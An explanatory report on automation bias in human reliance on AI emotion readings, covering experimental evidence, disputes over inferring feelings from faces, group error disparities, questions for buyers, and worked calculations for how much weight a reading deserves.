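# Automation Bias and the Weight People Give to AI Readings of Emotion

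## What automation bias is and what an emotion reading is

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its reliability warrants, and to discount evidence against it or not look for any. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits. The same problem now arises with software that infers what a person feels from their face, voice, bodily signals or text, and passes the result to someone who has to act on it. That result is an emotion reading, and it can be a label, a score or a sentence.

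A call handler at an insurance company is talking to a man about his claim, and a panel beside the live call shows "caller: angry, 82%". That line is the reading. The handler's judgement is what she comes to believe about the man, and it can draw on his words, his tone and the history of his claim as well as on the panel. Her decision is whether to pass him to a supervisor. A correct reading can still lead to a bad decision, because an angry man may get angrier when he is transferred to another stranger. The panel may also be wrong and do no harm, because the handler can hear that he is shouting over a drill. Automation bias affects the step from reading to judgement. Since the handler formally makes the decision, the panel supplies only a preparatory output, meaning a score, flag, ranking or summary for the person who decides.

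Companies already sell such panels. *Turning talk into actionable data* (2026), a press release from the Johannesburg technology company iOCO, advertises a small display on the agent's screen that shows the client's emotions as the client speaks. It suggests using the display to defuse tension or to choose when to close a deal. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers call-centre software that scores the customer's words and can alert a supervisor during the call.

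Researchers sort the resulting mistakes into two types. A commission error is acting on a wrong output despite available evidence against it. For example, the handler escalates because the panel shows "angry", even though the man has just explained that he is shouting because of the roadworks outside. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it. AWS's documentation page *Analyze conversations* describes an email alert to managers when a customer's sentiment in a chat turns negative, so that they can step in. A manager who gets used to these alerts may stop looking at chats that don't trigger them, and so miss a customer in trouble. The two types overlap when a panel always shows some label. If it shows "calm, 74%" for a desperate caller, it both gives a false reading and fails to flag the caller's distress.

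### The flight-simulator experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without a computer aid on the same simulated flight task. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Each of 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. Meanwhile, they watched a map for waypoints and four gauges for needles entering the red, and pressed a button for each event. There were 100 such events over eight trials of just over eight minutes each.

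Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which showed events and what to press in a corner of the screen. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and the map were always right but that the aid could be wrong. They designed the aid to fail on twelve events. On six it showed nothing, and on the other six it showed an instruction that conflicted with the instruments.

Students with the aid missed on average 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time (3.92 of six), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. On average, they guessed that the aid caught about 81% of events when it actually caught 94%, so overestimating its accuracy does not explain these errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments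 made more errors of both types.

Over all 100 events in the 1999 study, students with the aid gave more correct responses than students without it (88.67 against 83.68), according to the NASA report. The 1999 paper's abstract reports that the students without the aid outperformed the others, but this is true only of the twelve events on which the aid failed. On those events, the aided students gave about six fewer correct responses. On the 88 events where the aid was right, they gave about eleven more (83.03 against 71.85). If people kept reacting in the same way, the aid would stop improving overall performance once it failed on roughly one event in five. An aid can therefore be worth having even when automation bias is strong, depending on how often its output is wrong.

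Professional pilots did much the same as the undergraduates. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. A handler who says she treats the panel only as a hint may also believe it and still act on the panel alone.

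A more serious obstacle to applying the finding to emotion is that the simulator's instruments were always right, so anyone who followed the aid against them was wrong. A call handler has no such reliable check. The man's tone and words are evidence about his anger, but she can misread them, so she will sometimes be wrong to override the panel.

### From the cockpit to clinics and public offices

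Medicine has since become the field with the most studies. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reviews in which clinicians abandoned a correct judgement after wrong computer advice in 6% to 11% of cases, and in which faulty decision support raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%. In the paper's own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate shown. In about 7% of the aided estimates, an expert replaced a correct first assessment with a wrong one after bad advice.

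Other medical figures look far worse. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with a category suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. Much of the gap between these numbers and the 7% comes from what the researchers counted, so readers need to check this before comparing rates of automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues looked at the cases where the system was wrong, while Rosbach and colleagues divided by all aided estimates, including the many where the advice was good or the expert had already made an error.

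In public administration, the evidence is thin and mixed. Romeo and Conti found three studies. In one, people assessing a defendant's guilt leaned towards wrong AI assessments more often when they saw the assessments before forming their own view. The other two, on decisions about teachers' contracts and on police officers judging incident reports, found no general tendency to favour the machine's advice. People followed the advice when it matched what they already believed. In the study of teachers, participants were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher's name sounded Moroccan than when it sounded Dutch.

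### Complacency and justified trust

Complacency means monitoring the system, or the situation, less closely than the task requires. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, ties it to divided attention, when manual tasks compete with the automated one. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. A handler is complacent if she half listens while typing up her notes because she expects the panel to light up if anything goes wrong. If she listens closely, hears a level voice and still writes the panel's "angry" in the file, she shows automation bias without complacency.

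Romeo and Conti use the two terms interchangeably for simplicity, and the conditions do often occur together. The distinction still matters to whoever runs the call centre, because giving the first handler less typing might solve her problem but would not help the second.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, similarly distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, which is close to complacency, people follow the output without consulting contrary evidence that they could easily have consulted. In the strong form, they have paid attention to that evidence and follow the output anyway. Both forms require that the contrary evidence was accessible. These philosophers count evidence as accessible if someone with the training the job calls for could have recognised it. If a handler has so many calls that she cannot check the output, her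 errors are not automation bias, and the people who set the workload are at fault.

Justified trust is reliance that matches how good the system is. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a machine can be rational, for instance when it clearly outperforms people at something they cannot verify. Following a single wrong reading therefore doesn't prove bias. In the pathology experiment, by Jovchevski and colleagues' count, the experts made 560 estimates with AI support and replaced their own assessment with the program's in 67 of them. Switching improved the answer in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues treat the 38 as instances of strong automation bias, which seems too quick. An expert who gave the program exactly the weight it deserved would also sometimes give up a correct answer for a wrong one. Bias would show in the balance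 between harmful and helpful switches, and chance could easily produce a split of 38 to 29. AI support also improved the experts' performance overall.

### What reviewers regard as established for current AI

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies, eleven of them from health care, published between January 2015 and April 2025 with a total of 19,774 participants. In most of the studies, wrong AI recommendations led people, including professionals, to make errors they would otherwise have avoided. Professional experience and knowledge of the subject gave the best protection, but not complete protection. Trust in the system, a heavy workload and outputs that took a lot of work to verify made the problem worse. Explanations of the AI's output often failed to help and sometimes increased misplaced trust.

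The review cannot show how common automation bias is in ordinary use, because it included only studies about automation bias or over-reliance. Nearly half of its participants (9,000) came from a single study on identifying aircraft. Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias, two from public administration and one, with 114 participants, on mental health diagnoses. The mental health study is probably the closest in the review to the subject of this report, and the researchers attributed its result partly to an aversion to AI among mental health practitioners. Romeo and Conti answer that the three studies do not account for people who express doubts about the machine but still rely on it, as radiologists did in another experiment.

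Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are more guarded in the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They write that people show automation bias "in some contexts", with evidence from AI-assisted decisions including medical diagnosis, and that evidence from tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. Romeo and Conti, however, found no empirical support for the idea that stressing people's responsibility reduces the bias. Bengio and colleagues single out a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more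 favourably.

The finding about effort is the one most likely to carry over to a call centre. If the handler can accept "angry" with one click but has to type a reason to change it, more wrong labels will probably go uncorrected. This is an inference, because none of the tasks that Romeo and Conti list, and nothing in the passage by Bengio and colleagues, consists of judging an emotion. The sources show that people working with current AI sometimes follow wrong outputs even when the available evidence contradicts them, but not how strongly a reading of someone's feelings influences people.

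### The kinds of emotion reading in use

Emotion-reading systems mostly use signals from the body. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), a law firm's summary of European Commission guidance, mentions typing patterns, facial expressions, posture, movement and voice. Other systems use the words of a call or chat, or signals such as heart rate. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025) lists health care, advertising, surveillance and security as settings for these systems, besides the workplace. iOCO also advertises its voice analysis for hiring and fraud detection.

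The most familiar output is a category. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, another law firm's summary, lists many examples, including happiness, sadness, anger, embarrassment, contempt and amusement. The system picks one label from a fixed set and usually attaches a number. In "angry, 82%", the number normally expresses how highly the program scores that label relative to the others. It can be mistaken for a measure of how angry the person is, but a mildly irritated caller can get a higher figure than a furious one.

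Other systems rate the person on scales instead of naming an emotion. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from calm to agitated. Rage and terror both score as unpleasant and agitated, so a handler who sees only those two scores has to work out for herself which one she is hearing. The AWS score is a valence score that runs from -5 (most negative) to +5 (most positive). It rates only the sentiment of the customer's words rather than their whole emotional state, so a polite person in despair may score near the middle.

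Other readings are indices with names like "stress" or "engagement". A vendor combines several signals, perhaps pitch and speaking rate, or gaze and posture, into one number on its own scale. The name is an everyday word, but the formula defines what the number means, so two products can both report "stress" while measuring different things. A label such as "engagement" also covers attention and willingness to take part, as well as feeling.

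Language models have added another form of emotion reading, the free-text remark. Given a transcript, a model might write that the caller is frustrated at having to repeat himself and ought to speak to a supervisor. The remark may have no score to compare with anything, and it contains much more than a label does. It includes a feeling, a cause and a recommended action, so the handler gets the reading, the judgement and the decision together.

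## Finding out what an emotion reading is worth

An emotion reading of any of these kinds can be accurate in at least three senses. The system may correctly identify an outward sign, such as raised corners of the mouth or a louder voice. Its reading may match what observers would say the person feels, or it may match what the person actually feels. Researchers measure accuracy against a ground truth, meaning the answers they treat as correct, and their choice of ground truth determines which sense they are measuring. Most of this research concerns faces. The three senses also apply to voices and text, but the accuracy figures for faces do not.

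An experiment with preschool children shows how much a person's facial expression can differ from what they feel. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes how the psychologist Pamela Cole promised children a gift for finishing a task. The children then received a beautifully wrapped package with something disappointing inside, such as a broken pair of cheap sunglasses. They smiled and thanked the smiling stranger who had handed it over, but they often kept their eyes down, slumped their shoulders and made negative remarks about the present.

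Suppose a program analyses a close-up of one of these faces and outputs "happy". It has detected the movement correctly, because the lip corners and cheeks did rise. People looking at the same close-up would probably also say "happy", so the output would count as correct when compared with observers' labels. But the child was disappointed, so the output is wrong about the child's feelings. Testing the program on a thousand more close-ups would not reveal this kind of error if the labels used as correct answers came from people looking at close-ups.

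The sense that matters depends on the use. A speaker practising in front of a webcam wants to know how she comes across, so observers' opinions are the right standard. The call handler with "angry, 82%" on her panel wants to know how the man feels. His own report is imperfect because people can hide or misjudge their feelings, but it is closer to what she needs than a stranger's guess. Many published scores are based on such guesses, and Barrett and colleagues advise readers of emotion research to translate "accuracy" as "agreement".

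### The dispute over inferring emotion from faces

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for what they call the common view that a scowl expresses anger, a smile happiness, and so on for six emotions. A scowl is a good sign of anger only if angry people scowl most of the time (reliability) and people who are not angry mostly don't (specificity). Both also have to hold across situations and cultures. They found that reliability was better than chance but weak, that evidence of specificity was lacking in almost every area of research, and that too few studies had dealt properly with context and culture.

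*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a meta-analysis of the reliability of facial expressions, covering 76 studies and 4,487 participants. People experiencing one of the six emotions showed the expected expression about 22% of the time, and the correlation between expression and emotion was 0.31. Software that detected emotions only by the expected expression would miss nearly four in five of these episodes. Poor specificity causes false alarms. People also scowl when they are confused or concentrating, so the software may label a job applicant as angry when they are thinking hard about a question.

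Part of the support for the common view comes from how psychologists designed their experiments. In many of them, participants had to match a photograph of a posed face to one of a few emotion words or stories. When researchers supplied stories about being determined or puzzled, participants matched those to scowling faces too. In another study, Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania could describe the faces in their own words. They called scowling faces angry 65% of the time, but often used the same word for frowning, nose-wrinkling and gasping faces. Like participants given a short list, a program with seven fixed labels has to output one of them, even if the person is puzzled or in pain.

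Barrett and colleagues object to inferring a feeling from the face alone, but they don't claim that faces carry no information. They think that many measurements of the same person, taken across different situations, might do much better.

Psychologists in the basic-emotion tradition accept that expressions vary, but hold that each emotion has a core expression, which people suppress, exaggerate or adapt to local custom. Even if they are right, the buyer of an emotion-reading system gains little, because a camera does not record an expression that someone is holding back.

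Other defenders argue that the older research covered too few emotions and used too little data. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collected 45,231 recordings of people, largely in North America, Europe and Japan, reacting to 2,185 short videos. The ground truth was the viewers' own reports of their feelings, chosen from 34 emotions. For each video, the researchers used the viewers' average expression to predict their average reported feeling. The predictions correlated with the reports at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, and expressions predicted at least 12 distinct kinds of feeling. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, which uses the same theoretical framework, reports that 21 of 28 kinds of facial expression had very similar meanings across cultures. Barrett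 and colleagues have also questioned earlier findings of many distinct emotions because, according to *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, they suspect that the statistical method favours the categories the researchers started with.

The impressive correlations of 0.70 and 0.80 are for averages. Predictions from one person's expressions were only modestly accurate. A single American viewer's expressions captured 14.5% of the variation in the average expression, and a single Japanese viewer's captured 3.1%. A film studio could therefore learn a good deal about a trailer by pooling the faces of a test audience, but an interviewer has only one applicant's face to read. After people in pilot tests mentioned holding back, Cowen and colleagues also told viewers to use their faces expressively so that others could understand their feelings, an instruction that applicants and patients don't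 get. Several of the researchers, including Cowen, worked at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-reading models, so an independent replication would be welcome. Still, the two camps disagree less than their conclusions suggest about the single face in front of a decision-maker.

### How context and the observer's role change the reading

Different people can also read the same face differently. Han, Hoegen and colleagues (2025), in *How Expression, Context and Perspective Determine Judgments of Emotion*, had 100 people play a ten-round game in pairs over silent video. In each round, both players chose whether to split ten lottery tickets or try to steal them all. A player who stole got all ten if the other chose to split. Afterwards the players watched five-second clips of their own reactions and rated how positive or negative they had felt, then did the same for their partner's clips.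 The researchers also collected ratings of 400 of the clips from online bystanders, ten per clip, who knew the rules and the outcomes.

Software measured how much each player smiled. Smiling correlated at 0.15 with the players' ratings of their own feelings, at 0.21 with their partners' ratings and at 0.51 with the bystanders'. Smiles accounted for about 2% of the variation in how players said they felt. The bystander figure is not strictly comparable, because it uses the average of ten raters, which removes noise and raises the correlation. But a system trained on ratings like the bystanders' would probably learn to rely on smiles far more than the players' feelings justified. The partners' ratings correlated at only 0.40 with the players' own.

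Partners used the outcome of the round to interpret the face. They took a smile as a sign of pleasure when the smiler had done well, and ignored it when they themselves had just taken the smiler's tickets. That kind of discounting would have been right with the broken sunglasses, but it was a mistake in the game, because players who smiled reported feeling slightly better whatever the outcome. Compared with the players' own ratings, bystanders overestimated the happiness of players who stole and underestimated that of players who shared, perhaps because they equated happiness with winnings. Giving observers the context changes which emotion they see, but it doesn't always bring them closer to the person's own account.

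People also give the situation more weight when the face is less expressive. Han and Gratch (2025), in *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition*, used 100 clips from another run of the game and showed annotators the face, the outcome or both. For the most expressive faces, 82% of the judgements made with both were closer to the face-only judgements than to the outcome-only ones. For the least expressive faces, the face and the outcome had about equal influence.

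Bayesian cue integration describes how observers combine what they learn from a person's face and situation. For each emotion, the formula multiplies its probability given the face by its probability given the situation, divides by how common the emotion is in general, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the probability of pleasure is 0.8 given only the smile and 0.2 given only the loss of the tickets, and pleasure and displeasure are equally common. The two cues cancel out, so the combined probability of pleasure is 0.5. Han and Gratch amended the formula to give more weight to an expressive face, so a very broad smile would raise that probability above 0.5. With this change, the formula matched human judgements of the clips better. The formula models what observers conclude, and they can all be wrong about what the person smiling feels.

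### How well current models do

On some tests, general-purpose AI models that accept images now score higher than most people. Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o two versions of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. The original has 36 black-and-white photographs of the area around the eyes, each with four descriptions to choose from, and a newer multiracial version has 37 colour photographs. Answers are scored against the test's answer key. GPT-4o averaged 90% on the original, compared with 71% for 17,680 people, and 83% on the newer version, compared with 62% for 9,295 people.

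An average doesn't show how well the best human judges do, so Akben and colleagues also compared scores across the whole range. On the original test, GPT-4o's advantage was about 40 percentage points at the bottom of the range (the 3rd percentile), 17 in the middle and 4 near the top (the 97th percentile). The original photographs have circulated for years and were probably in GPT-4o's training data. The pattern was much the same for the newer set of photographs, which are less likely to have been in that data.

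Groups of people did better than the model. The researchers drew groups of 5 to 90 respondents and took the most popular answer to each question. Human groups got an estimated 99.8% right on the original test and 96.0% on the newer one, compared with 95.9% and 92.4% for groups of repeated GPT-4o runs. Voting can cancel out people's mistakes because they differ, but repeated runs of one model mostly make the same mistakes. Mixed groups, with one GPT-4o vote for every ten human votes, did best, at 99.9% and 97.1%. The people in them never saw the model's answers, so this result doesn't show how people do when they see those answers while deciding.

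The most popular human answer is almost always the official one, so the answer key records what observers tend to say. The faces in the original test are posed, as Barrett and colleagues point out, so the people pictured may not have felt the corresponding emotions. GPT-4o is now an old model, and its successors will probably score higher, but a higher score against this key would still mean closer agreement with observers.

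Context also helps models agree with observers. Han and Gratch gave the smaller GPT-4o mini a few frames from each clip and compared its ratings of how positive the player felt with those of annotators who knew the outcome of the round. The correlation was 0.20 when the model had only the face, 0.58 when the researchers added the outcome, and 0.68 when they also told it to give expressive faces more weight. The ground truth was again the observers' opinion, not the players' own feelings.

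Newer tests cover more kinds of material. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists MME-Emotion, a 2026 benchmark with 6,500 questions about video, sound and text. The benchmark draws on existing collections that include acted dialogues, scenes from the sitcom *Friends* and film clips. Since viewers supplied most of the labels in these collections, a high score mainly shows that a model labels performances the way viewers do. Another 2026 benchmark, VoxEmo, combines 35 collections of speech and accepts probabilities for several emotions as an answer. This suits recordings on which listeners disagree, and a buyer might prefer it to a single confident label.

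The scores of older commercial face-reading programs are mostly of historical interest, but they show how much test conditions can raise a product's score. Li, Yeh and Huang (2023), in *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*, measured 99.6% accuracy for a program called FaceReader on Western faces. The photographs showed people posing set emotions in a well-lit studio, and the researchers kept only those on which at least 90% of human raters agreed. They chose these conditions to estimate the best performance the program could reach. Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues (2024), in *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing*, cite a workplace study by Kaur and colleagues in which an emotion-reading system agreed with people's own reports less than 60% of the time. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute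 the whole gap to what the readings were compared with, but self-report and a natural setting both make the task harder.

### Different error rates for different groups

An overall score can hide large differences between groups. In 2018 Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial face-reading services. Both rated Black players as showing more negative emotion than white players, and one rated Black players as angrier even after Rhue adjusted for how much they smiled. Rhue had no record of what the players felt, so the study shows a difference in output but can't measure an error rate. Still, it is hard to think why the Black players would have been angrier in their photographs.

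Later evidence is mixed. Howell and colleagues summarise one audit in which software recognised some parts of facial expressions better on Black faces, and did worse on people over 34 and on the eye region of people wearing glasses. In another, images of women, African Americans and people over 40 got higher scores on measures related to smiling. Howell and colleagues stress that one algorithm may not make the same errors as another.

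Li and colleagues tested FaceReader and DeepFace, a free program, on Western and East Asian faces. FaceReader's accuracy fell from 99.6% on Western faces to 89.0% on East Asian ones, even with its special model for East Asian faces. DeepFace's fell from 87.1% to 76.5%. The errors were concentrated in negative emotions. FaceReader recognised every sad Western face but only 59% of the sad East Asian ones. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 65% for anger, but only from 100% to 96% for happiness. Someone using FaceReader to look for distress would therefore have missed it far more often in East Asian faces than in Western ones.

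Some of this gap is probably due to age. Only the East Asian collections included older adults, and in those collections FaceReader read 92% of young faces correctly and 77% of older ones. The gap between the young East Asian faces and the Western ones is still about eight points. The East Asian collections also had few negative faces (46 sad and 34 angry), and results varied a lot between the two collections. FaceReader recognised 17 of 19 angry faces in one and 5 of 15 in the other.

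GPT-4o may have scored lower on the multiracial eyes test because the newer test is harder, rather than because of the same problem. People's scores dropped by about as much, from 71% to 62%.

Scoring a system against observers' labels can also hide bias. If the people who label the training and test images tend to see anger in Black faces, a system can learn that habit and still get an excellent score. A system that agrees with observers equally often across groups may still not treat those groups equally. Testing for equal treatment requires a ground truth that does not depend on observers, such as what the people in the images reported feeling.

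### What to ask before buying

A buyer should start by asking what the ground truth was. If the vendor answers "human annotators", the buyer should ask what the annotators saw and heard, and whether they had to choose from a fixed list of emotions. A call centre that wants to know what callers feel needs a test against callers' own reports. If none exists, it could run a small one. Howell and colleagues built a simple web form on which people first wrote down how they felt and only then saw the software's label, because seeing the label first can shift a person's own answer towards it.

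The buyer should then ask who was in the test and request separate results for each combination of group and emotion that matters to the decision. A clinic could not have learned from FaceReader's results for happy faces how often it missed sadness in older East Asian patients. The figures should come from the version on sale, since an audit of an earlier version may no longer apply.

The test conditions should resemble those in which people will use the system. Recordings of actors in a studio are a poor guide to how well it will read a caller on a bad phone line with roadworks outside. If it will be used on nervous applicants, viewers who have agreed to be expressive are poor test subjects. It also helps to know whether the vendor scored individual readings or averages over many people.

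Finally, the buyer should ask how often an alarm will be false at the real base rate (the share of the buyer's callers who are angry). A vendor may have tested the system on recordings in which half the callers were angry. If only a few in a hundred of the buyer's callers are angry, a much larger share of the same system's alarms will be false.

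## Working out how much weight a reading deserves

Diagnosing automation bias requires knowing the deserved weight of an output, which is the weight that would make the person's final judgement most accurate. It depends on the person's errors as well as the system's, and on whether both misread the same people.

### Combining two ratings

Suppose the call handler rates how her caller feels from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good), and the panel shows a rating on the same scale. Neither rating is too high or too low on average. The standard deviation of the errors, which is roughly how far off a rating is on a typical call, is 20 points for the handler and 10 for the panel. The variances are the squares of these figures, 400 and 100.

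Let w be the weight on the panel, so that her final rating is w times the panel's rating plus (1 − w) times her own. If the errors are independent, so that knowing one would not help to predict the other, the variance of the final rating's error is

w² × AI variance + (1 − w)² × human variance

Raising w lets in more of the panel's error and less of hers. The total is lowest where a tiny increase in w would add exactly as much error as it removes, and that happens when w × AI variance equals (1 − w) × human variance. Solving for w gives

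w = human variance ÷ (human variance + AI variance)

Here that is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8, so she should move 80% of the way from her own rating to the panel's. Experimenters call this fraction the weight of advice. If she would have said 60 and the panel shows 30, her best rating is 36. With this weight, her final ratings will be off by about 8.9 points on a typical call, which is better than the panel alone.

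This is the two-source case of a weighting method that *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) attributes to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. The weights are optimal if the estimates are unbiased, the weights add up to one, and the aim is to minimise squared error. By that measure, one miss of 20 points is as bad as four misses of 10.

How much weight a reading deserves depends on both the person and the system. A colleague whose own errors have a standard deviation of only 5 points should give the same panel a weight of 0.2. If both handlers move halfway towards the panel's reading, the colleague is relying on it too much and the other handler too little.

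Suppose the panel's ratings are also 15 points too negative on average. Its mean squared error is then its variance plus the square of its bias, 100 + 225 = 325, and the best weight falls from 0.8 to 400 ÷ 725, or about 0.55. At that weight, the bias still makes the joint rating about 8 points more negative on average. A handler who doesn't know about the bias and keeps the weight at 0.8 makes it 12 points more negative.

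If the call centre has measured the bias, it can do better by adding 15 points to every panel rating and going back to a weight of 0.8. That works only if the bias is the same for everyone. A program that misses sadness mainly in one group, as FaceReader did with East Asian faces, needs a separate correction for that group and probably a separate weight.

### When both make the same mistakes

Bias lowers the weight that the panel deserves, but correlated errors can raise it. Go back to the unbiased panel, but let its errors correlate with the handler's at 0.5. The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, 0.5 × 20 × 10 = 100, and the formula becomes

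w = (human variance − covariance) ÷ (human variance + AI variance − 2 × covariance)

That gives 300 ÷ 300, or 1.0, so the handler should adopt the panel's number. She is as accurate as she was before, but her rating no longer improves the estimate. If she were the better judge, with a standard deviation of 10 to the panel's 20, the same arithmetic would give the panel no weight.

Emotion readings are likely to have this problem when the system was trained on observers' labels. Those labels record what people thought someone was feeling, and the handler or interviewer is another such observer. If a system has learned from bystanders like those in the lottery-ticket game to read too much into smiles, an interviewer watching the same smile will probably make the same mistake.

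Agreement between two readings is weak confirmation if they tend to be wrong in the same cases. If two judges are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If both are wrong in 12% of cases instead, they are right only 86% of the time when they agree. If they always make the same mistakes, their shared answer is right 80% of the time, the same as one judge's answer alone.

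Research outside emotion recognition has found that people and AI models tend to share errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared predictions by people and language models on forecasting and social-science questions, and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the model to concentrate on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

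*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that a weaker judge may add little to a stronger one. On 952 questions, people were right 49.9% of the time and the AI 68.9%. People were right on 85 of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with about 148 expected if their errors had been independent. Dividing the questions between people and the AI by confidence got 69.3% right, barely more than the AI alone.

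The way a workplace uses a system can also create shared errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) recommends measuring people's accuracy separately for the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong, because overall accuracy can stay the same while these two figures change. Suppose the panel is right on 80 calls out of 100. Working alone, a handler judges 56 of those 80 correctly and 14 of the other 20. When she can see the panel's reading, she judges 64 of the 80 correctly but only 6 of the 20. She scores 70 both times, but with the panel she catches less than half as many of its mistakes.

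Correlations are hard to estimate. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, methods that ignore them and weight each forecast by its past accuracy often do better than methods that try to include them. But the difficulty is greatest with many forecasts, and a call centre with one panel has only one correlation to estimate for each handler, or one for the whole team. It can do this if it collects enough reports from callers of how they felt.

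A handler who doesn't know how good the panel is has a harder problem. Byun and Wilder show that if she knows only that its ratings track the truth to some minimum degree, she is sure to gain from using it when its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with hers. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when that minimum is high enough, or her own ratings are poor enough, to offset the correlation.

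### A yes-or-no flag

Many systems produce a flag instead of a rating. Suppose a clinic's software analyzes check-in calls and flags patients who sound distressed. It flags 80% of distressed patients (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). If one patient in twenty is distressed, then out of 1,000 patients, 50 are distressed and the software flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 who are not distressed. Of these 135 flags, 40 are right, so a flagged patient has about a 30% chance of being distressed.

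The vendor could truthfully advertise 89.5% accuracy, since the software is right about 895 of the 1,000 patients. Software that never flagged anyone would have a higher accuracy, 95%, because it would be right about the 950 patients who don't need flagging.

Even a tool with high sensitivity can be wrong in most of its alarms when the event it predicts is rare. In *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, Slack and Barclay (2023) describe a study by Henson and colleagues that used smartphone data to predict relapse in schizophrenia with 89% sensitivity and 75% specificity. If 5% of the people monitored were about to relapse, only about 16% of that tool's alarms would be right.

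The clinic's flag is still informative, since it raises the probability of distress from 5% to 30%, and its absence lowers the probability to about 1%. A clinician can also combine the flag with what she has noticed herself. The software flags distressed patients eight times as often as others (80% against 10%), so a flag multiplies the odds of distress by eight. If she already puts the chance of distress at 30% (odds of 3 to 7) because the patient's voice is trembling, a flag raises it to 77% (odds of 24 to 7).

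That calculation assumes that the flag rests on different evidence from hers. If the software was reacting only to the same trembling voice, she should stay at 30%. Treating overlapping evidence as separate is called correlation neglect, and Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out its consequences in a mathematical model. With little overlap, people benefit from the AI even if they neglect the correlation. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse than they would have been without it, even though its output is informative. With heavy overlap, leaving the decision to either the person or the AI alone is always better.

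What the clinician should do at 30% depends on the costs. For yes-or-no decisions, Byun and Wilder use the rule that one should act when the probability of success exceeds the cost of acting as a share of what success is worth. If a follow-up call costs a tenth of what it is worth to reach a distressed patient, the clinic should call everyone with more than a 10% chance of distress. That means calling all 135 patients, even though 95 of them are probably fine. An ambulance costs far more than a call, so a 30% chance would not justify sending one to each of them.

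### Why following a wrong reading need not be bias

Researchers usually define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does. By that definition the clinic over-relies on its software 95 times, even though its policy is the best available. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a better standard in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They count only cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. A person over-relies if they choose the AI's answer in those cases more often than an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information would.

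Guo and colleagues also separate two ways of losing accuracy. Say a handler and her panel disagree on 100 calls about whether the caller is angry, and the panel is right on 70 of them. If nothing in the calls shows which 70, she should follow the panel every time. Following it on a random 70 calls may look well calibrated, but she would then be right only 58 times (49 when following it and 9 when overruling it). They call this reliance loss, because she relies on the panel at the wrong rate. If the calls contain clues to when the panel is wrong, such as roadworks in the background, following it 70 times might be exactly right, provided she picks the right 70. If she picks badly, they call the result discrimination loss. She can't fix that by trusting the panel more or less in general, and needs to get better at recognising its mistakes.

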